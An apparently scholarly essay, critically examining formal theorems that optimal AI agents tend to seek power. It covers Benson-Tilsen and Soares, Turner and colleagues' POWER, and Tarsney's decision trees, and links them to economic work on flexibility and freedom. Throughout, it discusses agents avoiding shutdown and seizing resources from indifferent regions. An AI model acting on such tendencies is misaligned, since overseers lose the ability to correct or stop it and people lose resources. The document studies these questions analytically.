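Even a good choice may provoke a response from others. *Resource Dependence Dynamics* examined what happens when two advertising agencies that share clients merge. Each shared client then has one fewer alternative, so it depends more on the merged agency. The study predicted that these clients would pull back to varying degrees, based on their other options and the value and history of the relationship. It found that mergers did provoke reactions from them, so an agency that merges to gain power over its clients may lose some of them.

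These studies partly answer the criticism, but each covers one type of response, and nobody has combined them into a general rule for predicting what an organization will do. Bostrom's thesis also lacks a rule for predicting what a machine will do. This matters more in his case, because a machine that earned the money for more computing power would be much less alarming than one that stole it.

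## The theorems about optimal agents

Bostrom argued informally that a wide range of goals would give an agent reason to gather resources and stay in operation. Several researchers have since tried to prove something like this. Their theorems concern an idealized agent that has a single measure of success, covering everything it cares about, and always takes the course with the highest expected score. This assumption removes Thorstad's gap between Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit, because the agent does whatever is best for all its goals taken together. The researchers then need to prove that the best course usually involves gathering resources or keeping options open.

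### A world divided into regions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) describes a world made up of separate regions. At each step, every region is in some state and the agent takes one action in each. The agent divides a stock of resources among the regions, and the actions it can take in a region depend on the resources it has allocated there. An action can use up resources, preserve them or produce more, and any resources the agent doesn't allocate carry over to the next step. Resources needn't be physical; a technology counts as one if some actions are impossible without it.

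The agent scores each region by the state it ends up in and adds up the scores. It is indifferent to a region if that region's score is the same whatever happens there. Suppose people live in a region to which a powerful machine is indifferent. We might hope that the machine would leave them alone, since it has nothing to gain from changing how they live. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal strategy takes resources from the region if two conditions hold:

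- The agent can extract resources from the region at no lasting cost. It may have to invest some first, as with the energy needed to make solar panels, but it must get them back and be able to spare them in the meantime.
- With the extracted resources, it can achieve a higher total score in the other regions than it ever could without them.

The proof starts with a strategy that takes nothing from the region. The strategy's total elsewhere can't exceed the best total achievable without the region's resources. Using those resources would give a higher total elsewhere, and the agent would lose nothing in the region because it doesn't care what happens there. So this strategy can't be optimal.

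Another theorem covers an agent that does care about the region, but not enough. Let Δ be the difference between the best and worst scores that the region could receive. The agent will still take resources from it if

best total elsewhere with the region's resources > best total elsewhere without them + Δ.

The agent's goal protects the region only if it gives at least as much weight to what happens there as to using the region's resources elsewhere.

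Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1. It wants 1s, and may value them more in some regions than in others. Suppose a factory has four 0s, a village has four 1s, and each 1 in the factory is worth one point. If the agent leaves the village alone, it has to burn two of the factory's bits to change the other two, and scores 2 there. If it burns all four of the village's bits, it can change all four in the factory and score 4 there.

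An indifferent agent therefore burns the whole village. If each 1 in the village were worth 0.4 points, leaving the village intact would bring the total to 3.6, still less than the 4 points from burning it. At 0.6 points each, the total would be 4.4, and the agent would leave the village intact.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that in this toy world the agent never leaves a region alone, whatever its values. That is slightly too strong, since the village survives at 0.6 points, but only because it already has what the agent wants. If the villagers had preferred the pattern 1, 0, 1, 0, the same agent would have burned both of their 0s for energy. So the villagers are safe only if the agent cares about roughly the same things as they do, not merely about the region.

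The general theorems guarantee only that the agent takes something from the region, possibly very little. In the toy world, it takes nearly everything because there is always another 0 to change elsewhere.

The model also lets the agent act everywhere at once. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that pointing to the far greater resources in space doesn't show that a machine would spare the Earth. We would have to show that stripping the Earth uses more resources than it yields, which they find implausible because each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day. Their argument holds for a machine that can mine the asteroids and the Earth at the same time. A machine that could manage only one project at a time would have to compare them, and might never mine the Earth. The model can represent this limit by treating the machine's time as a resource, but then the machine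 may have no time left for the Earth.

### States, rewards and POWER

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) starts from a Markov decision process, a standard model in machine learning. The process has finite sets of states and actions, and for each action in each state, it gives the probability of each possible next state. A reward function, R, assigns each state s a number R(s), which the agent receives at every step it spends there. A policy is a rule that tells the agent which action to take in each state.

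The agent may care less about later rewards. A reward t steps from now counts for γ^t of its full value, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. An agent with γ close to 1 is very patient. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 at the next step and 0.81 at the step after that. Receiving 1 at every step from now on is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

V\*(s, γ) is the highest discounted total that the agent can expect from state s, given R and assuming it follows the best policy. It measures how well the agent can do at one goal. Turner and colleagues think of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, so they average over many reward functions. If D is a probability distribution over reward functions, then

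POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where E stands for the average when we draw R from D. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in state s and can't affect the reward for being there now. The fraction at the front turns a total into an average. The weights on future steps, γ + γ² + γ³ + …, add up to γ / (1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ) / γ gives a weighted average reward per step. Without this fraction, the totals would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

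Suppose we draw each state's reward separately, with every number between 0 and 1 equally likely. An agent that has been shut down can only stay as it is, so it receives the same reward forever. That reward averages 1/2, so the agent's POWER is 1/2. An agent that can stay where it is or move freely to one other state can choose the higher of two rewards, which averages 2/3, so its POWER is 2/3.

Restricting the agent's movement gives a figure in between. Suppose an agent starts in a room where it can stay as long as it likes, next to a cupboard that it must leave after one step. At the first step it can choose whichever has the higher reward, but at the second it will be in the room either way. This pattern then repeats. The agent's POWER in the room is (2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

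With rewards drawn in this way, an agent that can freely reach and stay in any of n states has POWER n / (n + 1). An agent that already has many options gains little POWER from one more. Going from one state to two adds about 0.17, while going from 99 to 100 adds about 0.0001.

Choices the agent can easily undo also have little effect on its POWER. If the agent can move between two states in a single step in either direction, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, or 0.01 when γ is 0.99, again with rewards between 0 and 1. Large differences in POWER come mainly from changes that are hard to reverse, and shutdown is the clearest example.

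The formula measures an agent's power by what the best policy would achieve, even if the agent has no way of finding that policy. Some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version of POWER that uses the policies the agent would actually come up with. In their example, one route leads to two end states that are easy to find. A second leads to one that is easy to find and two that the agent could reach only by hitting on two particular actions out of an astronomically large number. The second route has more POWER by the original formula, but the agent can do more in practice with the first. Under the modified definition, an agent can gain power just by learning more about its world, which fits Bostrom's inclusion of cognitive enhancement on his list.

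### What "most" means

POWER depends on which reward functions we average over. If the only reward function in D rewarded nothing but being shut down, the shutdown state would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues avoid choosing a distribution by asking what happens when the same rewards are reshuffled among states.

Suppose an agent can go through a door on the left, which leads to one room, or a door on the right, which leads to a choice of two. It will stay for ever in whichever room it picks, and only the reward there matters to it. There are six ways to distribute rewards of 1, 2 and 3 among the rooms:

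| Left room | First right room | Second right room | Best door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Right |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Right |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Left |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Left |

The right door is best in four of the six arrangements. We can show without counting that at least as many arrangements favour the right door as the left. If the left door is best, swapping the reward in the left room with the one in the first right room makes the right door best. Different arrangements stay different after the swap, so each one that favours the left has its own counterpart that favours the right. This works for any three numbers, and we don't need to know which rewards are likely.

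Turner and colleagues use "most" in a technical sense based on this argument. Reshuffling a distribution D over reward functions means moving the rewards around in the same way in every reward function D covers. They write f ≥most g, where f and g might be the POWER of two states, if for every distribution D of the relevant kind, at least as many reshufflings of D make f greater than g as make g greater than f. D can consist of a single reward function, as in the table.

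This is weaker than "most" in ordinary English, because an even split satisfies it. For many of their results, Turner and colleagues add a condition under which the reverse claim, g ≥most f, is false. That rules out an even split for at least one D, though not for every D. If all three rooms had the same reward, for example, neither door would ever be better.

The size of the majority also doesn't follow from the swapping argument. If there were 99 rooms on the right and all the rewards were different, the right door would be best in 99 per cent of arrangements. Turner and colleagues expect that more complex environments generally produce stronger tendencies, but they don't prove it.

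### The two main results

Both results compare what the agent can do after different choices. A policy's record lists the discounted number of visits the agent will make to each state, and F(s) is the set of records for all policies starting from s. F(s) *contains a copy* of F(s′) if swapping the labels of some pairs of states can turn every record in F(s′) into a record in F(s). The agent can then do at least as much from s as from s′, ignoring which particular states are involved. Turner and colleagues prove that, in this case, POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ) for every γ from 0 to 1.

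The first main result applies this idea to actions. Let F(s, a) be the records for policies that take action a in state s, and let P(s, a, γ) be the probability that a is optimal in s when we draw the reward function from D.

**Keeping options open.** Suppose that F(s, a) contains a copy of F(s, a′). Suppose also that the agent, starting from s, can reach the states that lie beyond a and a′ only by taking one of those two actions, or an equivalent one, in s. Then for every γ from 0 to 1,

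P(s, a, γ) ≥most P(s, a′, γ).

Action a also tends to lead to at least as much POWER as a′ if the agent can't return to s after taking a′.

The result suggests, for instance, that a robot in a room with a vase will usually do better not to break it right away, because afterwards it could never be in a room with the vase intact. The same reasoning that leads a machine to resist shutdown can also lead it to avoid irreversible damage to its surroundings.

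The condition about copies is hard to satisfy because the records must match step by step. Suppose the two rooms on the right are at the end of a corridor that takes one step to cross and has a reward of 0. The left room has a reward of 2, the better right room has a reward of 3, and γ is 0.5. Going left is worth 2 and going right only 1.5, so the agent goes left. The right door still leads to more rooms, but the theorem doesn't apply because the corridor's delay keeps the records from matching.

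The other main result avoids this problem by considering an agent so patient that only its long-run average reward matters. Each policy leads to a long-run pattern, which is the share of time the agent spends in each state.

**Ending up in the larger set.** Let A and B be sets of long-run patterns that the agent can reach from s. Suppose that A contains a copy of B. Suppose also that the patterns in A and B have no states in common with any other pattern that could be uniquely best for some reward function. Then

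P(A) ≥most P(B),

where P(A) is the probability that some pattern in A gives the highest average reward. The corridor makes no difference now, because crossing it takes up a vanishing share of the agent's time.

Turner and colleagues draw a conclusion about shutdown from this. If the agent could stay forever in a given state, and also in at least one other, then for most reward functions (in their technical sense of "most") it is optimal to end up somewhere other than the given state. If there are two others, the reverse claim, that ending up in the given state is optimal for most reward functions, fails. Models of this kind often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, so a patient optimal agent will tend to avoid it.

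In the video game Pac-Man, ghosts chase the player through a maze. Turner and colleagues describe a position where going left means immediate death, while the other directions leave thousands of long-run patterns available. For most reward functions, a patient agent should not go left. The result does not depend on the game's usual scoring, because the reward functions can assign any rewards.

The result is about where the agent ends up, so it doesn't imply that the agent will avoid passing through a state. A robot may well pause in the middle of a room even if that would be a poor place to stay forever. But if the agent can never leave a shutdown state, entering that state means ending up there.

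In this model, shutdown is a state with a reward, like any other. If the left room in the table were shutdown, the agent would choose it in two of the six arrangements. This fits Thornley's theorem that a machine's reason to avoid shutdown depends on which future it prefers. Turner and colleagues also count how many goals favour each future. The count depends partly on the modeller's decision to represent shutdown as one state and continued operation as many, and what we can infer from it about real machines is a further question.

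### Decision trees

Tarsney thinks these theorems assume too much. Turner and colleagues assume that the agent cares about a sum of separate rewards received over time, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume special rules about how regions and resources change. Tarsney's agent instead moves through a decision tree, where its choices settle some branches and chance settles others. Every path leads to one of a finite number of outcomes, which the agent can value in any way.

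The agent's strategy fixes the probability of each outcome. Tarsney calls a set of such probabilities a lottery, and writes L(t) for all the lotteries available to an agent at the start of a tree t, including those it can get by choosing at random between strategies. The agent chooses the branch that offers the lottery with the highest expected utility.

Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goals by drawing its utilities at random. He assumes that swapping utilities between outcomes does not change an assignment's probability, that no range of possible utilities has zero probability, and that the agent is almost certain to care which outcome it gets. An agent that is equally happy with two options picks one at random.

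He then distinguishes three strengths of instrumental convergence. Suppose that, on some definition of power, one branch gives the agent more power than another. Seeking that kind of power is *weakly* convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the first branch as the second, *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to choose the first, and *absolutely* convergent if it chooses the first with probability 1.

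For example, suppose a council will build a library, a swimming pool or a park, each with a probability of one third. A machine with no influence can only accept this lottery. A second machine can either accept it or raise the library's probability to one half, leaving a quarter for each of the others. The second machine has every option the first has and more, so it has more power in the sense that Tarsney calls *inclusion*. The extra power is useful only to an agent that values the library above the average of the other two. If half of all random agents do, they will all choose to have the influence. The rest will be indifferent and toss a coin, so three quarters of all agents will choose it.

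Now suppose that the machine can raise any one of the three probabilities to one half. It can then shift the original lottery's probabilities at least slightly in every direction. Tarsney calls this *interiority*, because the powerless machine's lottery lies strictly inside the set of lotteries now available. Any agent that isn't completely indifferent can use this influence to do better, so with probability 1, a random agent will choose to have it.

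These two definitions can't compare a machine that has influence over the library with one that has influence over the pool. Tarsney therefore adds two more, which allow us to relabel the outcomes before comparing the sets. His first four propositions are as follows:

| What it means to have more power | How convergent it is |
|---|---|
| Inclusion | Strictly, but not absolutely |
| Interiority | Absolutely |
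| Inclusion after relabelling | Weakly, but not strictly |
| Interiority after relabelling | Strictly, but not absolutely |

The most surprising result is that, under inclusion after relabelling, an option can give strictly more power without being more likely to be chosen. Suppose that going up gives the library, pool and park probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice of two lotteries, which give them probabilities of (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If we swap the library and the pool, the lottery from going up becomes the first of these, so going down gives strictly more power. But every agent that prefers the library to the pool goes up, and every agent that prefers the pool goes down. A random agent is equally likely to do either, because the second lottery is useful only to agents that would have gone down anyway.

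Interiority after relabelling means that a majority of random agents, but not all of them, will choose the more adjustable branch. Suppose one branch gives the pool a fixed 80 per cent chance and each of the other two outcomes 10 per cent. Another branch gives the library about 80 per cent and lets the agent adjust all the probabilities a little. More random agents will choose the adjustable branch, but an agent that cares only about the pool will choose the fixed one. Tarsney also proves that no ranking that covers every pair of trees can be convergent in the way he requires.

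He then applies these definitions to survival and information. A destroyed agent can do nothing, so it has only one lottery available. If it could get that same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, then survival gives it at least as wide a choice as destruction. Assuming that it could is often a reasonable idealization, but the assumption can fail when other people respond to the agent's destruction. For example, if the council would build the park in memory of the machine, the machine might be unable to guarantee a park while it exists.

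Free information also never reduces an agent's choices, because the agent can always ignore it. This is closely related to Good's theorem that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximizes expected utility.

### Are the results true by definition?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow says that if we define power as the ability to pursue your ends effectively and without costs, it is a tautology that power is useful. This makes the claim easy to prove but uninteresting. Tarsney, who quotes this passage, uses slightly different definitions that don't refer to the agent's actual ends, but he admits that the results for inclusion and interiority may look similarly trivial. Benson-Tilsen and Soares likewise say that their theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious.

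Tarsney replies that his results also show that agents will make sacrifices and take risks to gain power. Suppose the powerless machine can try to gain the ability to raise any one of the three probabilities to one half, but a failed attempt guarantees its worst outcome. If it cares only about the library, success would raise its expected utility from 1/3 to 1/2, so it will accept any risk of failure below one in three. If it likes the library and the pool equally and dislikes only the park, success would raise its expected utility from 2/3 to 3/4, so it will accept any risk below one in nine. Every other agent that cares about the outcome has a limit between these two, so all of them would accept a risk of one in ten.

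This is a good reply, but it goes only a little beyond the original result. An agent that strictly prefers a more powerful position will always accept some small risk to get there. How much risk it will accept is more interesting, and depends on the situation and the agent's goals. In the council example we can work out a limit that holds for every goal, but Tarsney's propositions don't provide one in general.

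Turner and colleagues have a different defence. They anticipate the suspicion that optimal agents seek POWER by definition, and give a counterexample. A patient agent can go north, to a state with POWER of 3/4, or north-east, to a state with POWER of 2/3. The northern state lets it end up anywhere the north-eastern one does, and in one other place. But going north-east is optimal with probability 2/3, because for most reward functions going north is a detour. The connection between POWER and optimal action therefore needs proof, and it holds only under certain conditions.

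The charge of triviality is fairest when the agent gains new options, keeps all its old ones, and loses nothing else. Almost everyone would agree that such a gain can't hurt an ideal reasoner. People disagree about how often real agents can make such gains, and the theorems assume an answer when they describe the agent's situation.

### Options and resources

Omohundro and Bostrom were particularly worried about agents acquiring matter, energy and money. Only Benson-Tilsen and Soares include resources explicitly in their model. They define resources by their role in making actions possible, and an agent can always leave spare resources unused, so having more never hurts. Rawls made a similar assumption when he said that nobody has to accept a larger share than he wants. Survival is harder to model because the agent stands outside its world, so it isn't in any region where it could be destroyed.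 Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest stipulating that if certain regions enter certain states, the agent's actions no longer have any effect. They admit this is somewhat ad hoc.

Turner and colleagues' model has the opposite strengths. It represents shutdown naturally, but the theorems are stated only in terms of states and the futures that can follow from them. A resource matters only if the modeller builds the environment so that having it makes more futures possible. For example, a rover with one tank of fuel might be able to reach two sites, and one with two tanks might be able to reach five. If collecting the second tank is safe, a patient rover will tend to collect it. But suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the rover will break down permanently on the way to the fuel. Every future on that route then includes some chance of a breakdown, so none of them matches reaching a nearby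 site with certainty, and the theorem no longer applies. Acquiring resources in the real world often involves such a risk.

Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad objects that they offer no extended argument for this conjecture. He also reports Gallow's argument that disempowering people might reduce a machine's options, since it could leave the machine with fewer agents to interact with.

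Tarsney mentions resources only as an illustration of interiority. More money, energy or computing power might let an agent do better at whatever it wanted, and so give it more power in every direction. He calls this connection tenuous because it requires much idealization. A machine that spends a year raising money to influence the council can't also spend that year talking to the councillors, who may have made their decision by the time it has the money. Tarsney accepts that most or all choices involve trade-offs like this, and that real options will rarely if ever satisfy inclusion or interiority exactly.

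To get from conclusions about options to conclusions about resources, we need a premise about the world, such as Omohundro's claim that all computation and physical action use matter and energy. None of the theorems proves this premise. Benson-Tilsen and Soares build something like it into their model by making the agent's actions depend on its resources, while Turner et al. and Tarsney leave the modeller to supply it.

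## Earlier mathematics of flexible means

Economists proved results about means that serve many ends long before anyone proved theorems about power-seeking machines. The most familiar result concerns money, and consumer theory textbooks treat it as elementary.

### Budgets

Suppose a shopper has £50 and prices are fixed. If she gets another £10, she can still buy anything she could have bought before, so she can do at least as well, whatever her tastes. To show that she can do better, economists assume that whatever basket she buys, she would prefer some slightly different one. That basket might cost more than £50, but if it is similar enough to the first, it will cost less than £60, so she can now afford it.

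This is already a convergence result for money. In one respect it is stronger than most of the theorems about machines, because it holds for every taste that meets the assumption, not just for most tastes. Tarsney gets a result this strong only when an agent's new options extend in every direction. Consumer theory relies instead on an assumption about tastes, which excludes people like the man who wants nothing but a stick of gum. The result also leaves out whatever the shopper might have to do to get the extra £10.

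The shopper takes prices as given. The sociologist James Coleman, in *The Mathematics of Collective Action* (1973), and again in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990), worked out something like prices for resources that people control but may not sell for money, such as votes. In his model, each actor controls some share of each resource and has an interest in each, and one actor's interests add up to 1. Two equations then define power and value in terms of each other:

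- An actor's power is the total value of the resources it controls.
- A resource's value is the sum of all the actors' interests in it, each multiplied by that actor's power.

Suppose Carla controls a town's roads budget and Dev controls its schools budget. Carla's interest is 0.8 in roads and 0.2 in schools, and Dev's is 0.6 in roads and 0.4 in schools. Carla's power equals the value of the roads budget, so

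Carla's power = 0.8 × Carla's power + 0.6 × Dev's power.

It follows that 0.2 × Carla's power = 0.6 × Dev's power, so Carla has three times as much power as Dev. If their power adds up to 1, she has 0.75 and he has 0.25. Coleman assumes that actors divide their power in proportion to their interests. Carla therefore uses 0.6 on roads, which secures 80 per cent of the roads budget (value 0.75), and 0.15 on schools, which secures 60 per cent of the schools budget (value 0.25).

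Carla is more powerful because Dev wants what she controls more than she wants what he controls. His interest is 0.6 and hers is 0.2, so she has three times his power. This ratio quantifies Emerson's relation between power and dependence. If Dev's interest in roads fell to 0.2, the two would have equal power, even though Carla would still control the same things.

For an actor who can't affect these values, power in Coleman's sense works like a shopper's budget, and having more of it helps the actor whatever their interests are. Turner and colleagues don't discuss Coleman, and their model doesn't represent other people's wants separately. A modeller would have to include Dev's willingness to trade in the environment, as a fact about which states Carla can reach.

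### Choosing a menu before knowing one's tastes

Planners often have to commit themselves before they know which goods people will want. A government might therefore prefer machinery that can make many kinds of goods, even if specialized machinery would be cheaper for any one of them. Koopmans (1962) tried to give this idea a formal basis in *On Flexibility of Future Preference*, which he published in 1964. The attempt concerned a present preference for flexibility about what one will prefer later, both between different goods and between having the same goods at different times. He later described it in a paper on economic growth in the volume *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*.

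The standard result came from Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*. He considered someone who first chooses a menu and later chooses one item from it. If she already knew her tastes, a menu would be worth as much to her as its best item. A restaurant serving fish and steak would then be no better than one serving only the dish she prefers. Kreps kept the principle that a menu is at least as good as any part of it, but allowed two menus combined to be strictly better than either alone.

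He needed one further condition. If adding sausages to a menu makes it no better, then adding them still makes no difference after the restaurant has added curry. Kreps proved that when there are finitely many items, anyone whose ranking of menus satisfies these conditions ranks them as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. The economist Philipp Sadowski writes the formula with a probability for each taste. With k for a taste, μ(k) for its probability and u_k(x) for the value of item x under that taste, the value of a menu A is

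V(A) = Σ μ(k) × max u_k(x),

where the maximum is over the items in A and the sum is over all the tastes.

Suppose that next month a woman is equally likely to be in either of two moods. In the first, fish is worth 10 to her and steak 2. In the second, fish is worth 4 and steak 8.

| Menu | First mood | Second mood | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Steak | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Fish and steak | 10 | 8 | 9 |

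A menu with both fish and steak is worth more to the diner than either dish alone because she can wait to choose until she knows her mood. If she were certain to prefer fish, adding steak to the menu would be worth nothing to her.

### The same formula as POWER

Turner and colleagues cite neither Koopmans nor Kreps, so the comparison here rests on the two definitions and is not one that they make.

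A robot is in a corridor with two rooms, Fish and Steak. It can enter either room and must then stay there forever. It has one of two equally likely reward functions, which assign the rooms the same numbers as the woman's moods assign the dishes. The discount factor γ is 0.9. Under the first reward function, the robot goes to Fish and receives 10 at every step from the next one on, for a discounted total of 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 + … = 90. Multiplying this by (1 − γ) / γ, which is 1/9, gives 10. Under the second, the robot goes to Steak, and the same calculation gives 8. Its POWER in the corridor is the average, 9, which is also the value of the full menu. If someone locked the door to Steak, its POWER would fall to 7.

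The match is not special to this example. In general, the parts of the two formulas correspond as follows:

| Kreps's formula | POWER |
|---|---|
| A menu | All the records of visits that the agent's policies could produce from a state |
| An item on the menu | One such record |
| A future taste | A reward function |
| The item's value under that taste | The average reward per step, weighted by γ, that the record would bring |
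| The probability of that taste | The probability of that reward function |

So POWER is a special case of Kreps's formula, in which the items are whole futures and each future's value comes from adding up rewards state by state. (If there are infinitely many reward functions, an integral replaces the sum.)

Nehring (1999) comes even closer to the later theory. Nehring studied people who maximize their expected "indirect utility", economists' term for the value of the best option someone can get, when chance decides which menu they will face. Turner and colleagues similarly average the POWER of the states that an action might lead to when its result is uncertain.

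#### Whose uncertainty?

The two formulas match, but they describe different kinds of uncertainty. The diner, like Rawls's parties, doesn't know what she will want. Only an observer is uncertain about the robot's goal, so a robot that wants to be in Fish gains nothing from being able to enter Steak.

Whether an agent knows its preferences when it chooses affects what we can predict about its choice. Suppose again that one door leads to a single room and another to a choice of two, with each room's value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Someone who has to choose a door before learning her tastes will always choose the second, because its expected value is higher. Among agents that already know their reward functions, only two thirds will choose the second door.

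The two kinds of agent can even tend to make different choices. In Turner and colleagues' example of a detour, a patient person who had to choose before learning her tastes should go north, where POWER is higher, but most agents that know their reward functions go north-east. Turner and colleagues explain that POWER depends on the mean of how well agents could do, while the probability that an action is optimal behaves more like a median.

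Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, points out that models like Kreps's can't separate how likely a taste is from how much is at stake under it. If the diner's first mood had a probability of 1/4 instead of 1/2, but everything mattered twice as much to her in that mood, it would contribute as much to each menu's value as before. Sadowski's remedy is to let her choice of menu depend on information she receives. POWER has the same ambiguity, because a state can have high POWER by helping many goals a little or a few goals a lot. To predict how often agents will choose something, we have to count goals as well as average over them, and Kreps's theorem doesn't do that.

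### Counting options

Kenneth Arrow turned the same formula into a measure of freedom in *A Note on Freedom and Flexibility* (1995). *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster, 2010) explains that Arrow assigned a probability to each utility function a person might come to have. One set of options then offers more freedom than another if the expected utility of its best option is higher. If we know the person's utility function, only the best option matters. If every ranking of the options is equally likely, Arrow's measure can reduce to counting the options.

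We can check this directly with three options. Suppose a person's favourite is worth 3, her second choice 2 and her last choice 1, and that all six rankings are equally likely. Any single option is then worth 2 on average. Any two are worth 8/3 on average, because the better one is her favourite two thirds of the time and her second choice otherwise. All three are worth 3, because they always include her favourite.

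POWER behaves the same way when we draw every state's reward independently from the same distribution. If an agent can move freely among its states, its POWER then depends only on the number of states.

Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu had reached the counting rule in 1990 without mentioning tastes, because they were interested in the value of freedom itself rather than its usefulness. Foster sets out their three axioms:

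- All menus with only one option offer the same freedom.
- Two options always offer more freedom than either one alone.
- Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing the same option from both, doesn't change which offers more freedom.

Only ranking menus by their number of options satisfies all three axioms. The first axiom ranks all one-option menus equally. Adding options one at a time extends this result to all menus of the same size, and the second axiom then ranks larger menus above smaller ones.

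The obvious objection is that this measure counts trivial options fully. A prisoner who can choose any of fifty identical cells has more freedom on this measure than a graduate who can choose between medicine and engineering. This results mainly from the first axiom, which makes the quality of an option irrelevant. Foster shows that even with weaker versions of the other two axioms, the ranking must still count options, except that it may stop counting beyond some number or rank all menus equally.

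This objection also applies to the theorems about machines. Suppose two doors each lead to one room, and a patient agent's reward is equally likely to be higher behind either door. Now suppose the modeller records whether the lamp in the right-hand room is on or off, and lets the agent control it. The right door then leads to two states instead of one, and if all three states have different rewards, it is the better choice in two thirds of the ways to assign those rewards. If the modeller does the same for a lamp in the left-hand room, the advantage disappears. The theorem doesn't determine whether the lamps should count, because that depends on whether agents are likely to care about them.

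Economists have tried to improve on counting. Sher (2015), in *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom*, uses an approach from Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe, who assign values to attributes instead of options. A menu's value is the total value of the attributes that at least one of its options has. If cheap travel is worth 2 and fast travel is worth 3, a menu containing only a slow, cheap bus is worth 2. Adding a second bus that differs only in colour adds nothing, but adding a fast train raises the total to 5. Nehring and Puppe's work shows that ranking menus this way is formally equivalent to ranking them by preference for flexibility, so the same mathematics can discount trivial options. But someone has to decide which attributes matter and how much.

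### Empowerment

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a quantity they named empowerment, which a robot could maximize to behave sensibly before it has a task. Empowerment measures how much the robot can influence what its sensors will register after a certain number of steps. Formally, it is the greatest possible mutual information between the robot's actions and its later observations, meaning how much we could learn about one from the other. If the robot's actions fully determine what happens, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different observations it can bring about, so eight possible observations give 3 bits. If the robot's only action were to press a button that put it in one of eight places at random, its empowerment would be zero, because it could not influence where it ended up.

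In a world without chance, then, empowerment ranks situations exactly as Pattanaik and Xu's rule would rank menus of observations. Turner and colleagues don't mention this link to economics, but they compare empowerment with POWER and argue that POWER gives better results.

One of their complaints is that empowerment depends on an arbitrary number of steps. For instance, a robot might start in a hall with two side rooms and have to return to the hall after each visit. After any odd number of steps it can be in either room, so it has 1 bit of empowerment. After any even number it must be in the hall, so it has none. Its empowerment therefore keeps alternating between 1 and 0 bits as the number of steps grows. POWER instead approaches about 0.58 as the agent becomes more patient, if rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

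Empowerment also doesn't measure which choices an agent can combine over time. Suppose a tourist can visit a museum or a market in the morning, and a concert or a play in the evening. On one tour, the museum leads only to the concert and the market only to the play. On another, she can combine them however she likes. Both tours offer two possibilities in the morning and two in the evening, so her empowerment is 1 bit at either time. But only the second tour lets her visit the museum and see the play. The second tour contains every sequence that the first does, and by Turner and colleagues' definition, it gives her at least as much POWER for most reward functions.

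They are right about this case, though they concede that empowerment could be adjusted, perhaps by measuring influence over whole sequences of states. A robot without a task can maximize empowerment without anyone specifying possible goals, while POWER requires a probability distribution over reward functions. Turner and colleagues report that, in other researchers' work on games, an agent that minimizes a human player's empowerment acts as an adversary, and one that maximizes it tends to be helpful.

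Suppes (1987), in *Maximizing Freedom of Decision*, suggested that people often reasonably maximize their later freedom of choice instead of their current expected utility. He anticipated the reply that a complete utility function would include the benefits of later freedom, but doubted that people have complete utility functions. The theorems about optimal agents assume that machines have them.

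### The turnpike

In a single sentence, Turner and colleagues mention one economic precedent, turnpike theory, which studies how certain paths of accumulation tend to be optimal. They cite it as an earlier study of convergence, alongside convergent evolution in biology, in which flight evolved separately several times. Turnpike theory resembles Omohundro's claim about resources much more closely than this comparison suggests.

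Turnpike theory is named after the American toll motorway. Drivers on long journeys often go out of their way to join a turnpike and leave it only near their destinations, so drivers with very different destinations may spend most of their time on the same road. Economists proved a similar result about growth. In the classic version, a planner wants an economy to have as much as possible of a particular mix of goods at a distant date. Under suitable conditions, the best plan keeps the economy close to its fastest path of balanced growth for most of the time, whatever the mix.

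In a much simpler case, suppose two rulers each have a tonne of grain, which doubles each year if they sow it all. They can exchange grain for other goods at any time. One wants as much linen as possible in ten years, and the other wants as much wine as possible. Both should sow the whole crop every year for ten years, then exchange all 1,024 tonnes. If they wanted the linen or wine next week instead, growing grain would be useless to both.

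This is a convergence result about acquiring resources, which Turner and colleagues only conjecture for their own agents. It has much the same limitation as Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems, because the model assumes that resources can produce more resources. It also does not cover taking resources from others.

### What the later theorems add

Turner and colleagues describe their work as the first formal theory of the statistical tendencies of optimal policies in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards. None of these precedents contradicts that claim, because it concerns how often certain actions are optimal, not the value of having options. Their model differs from the economists' models in other ways too.

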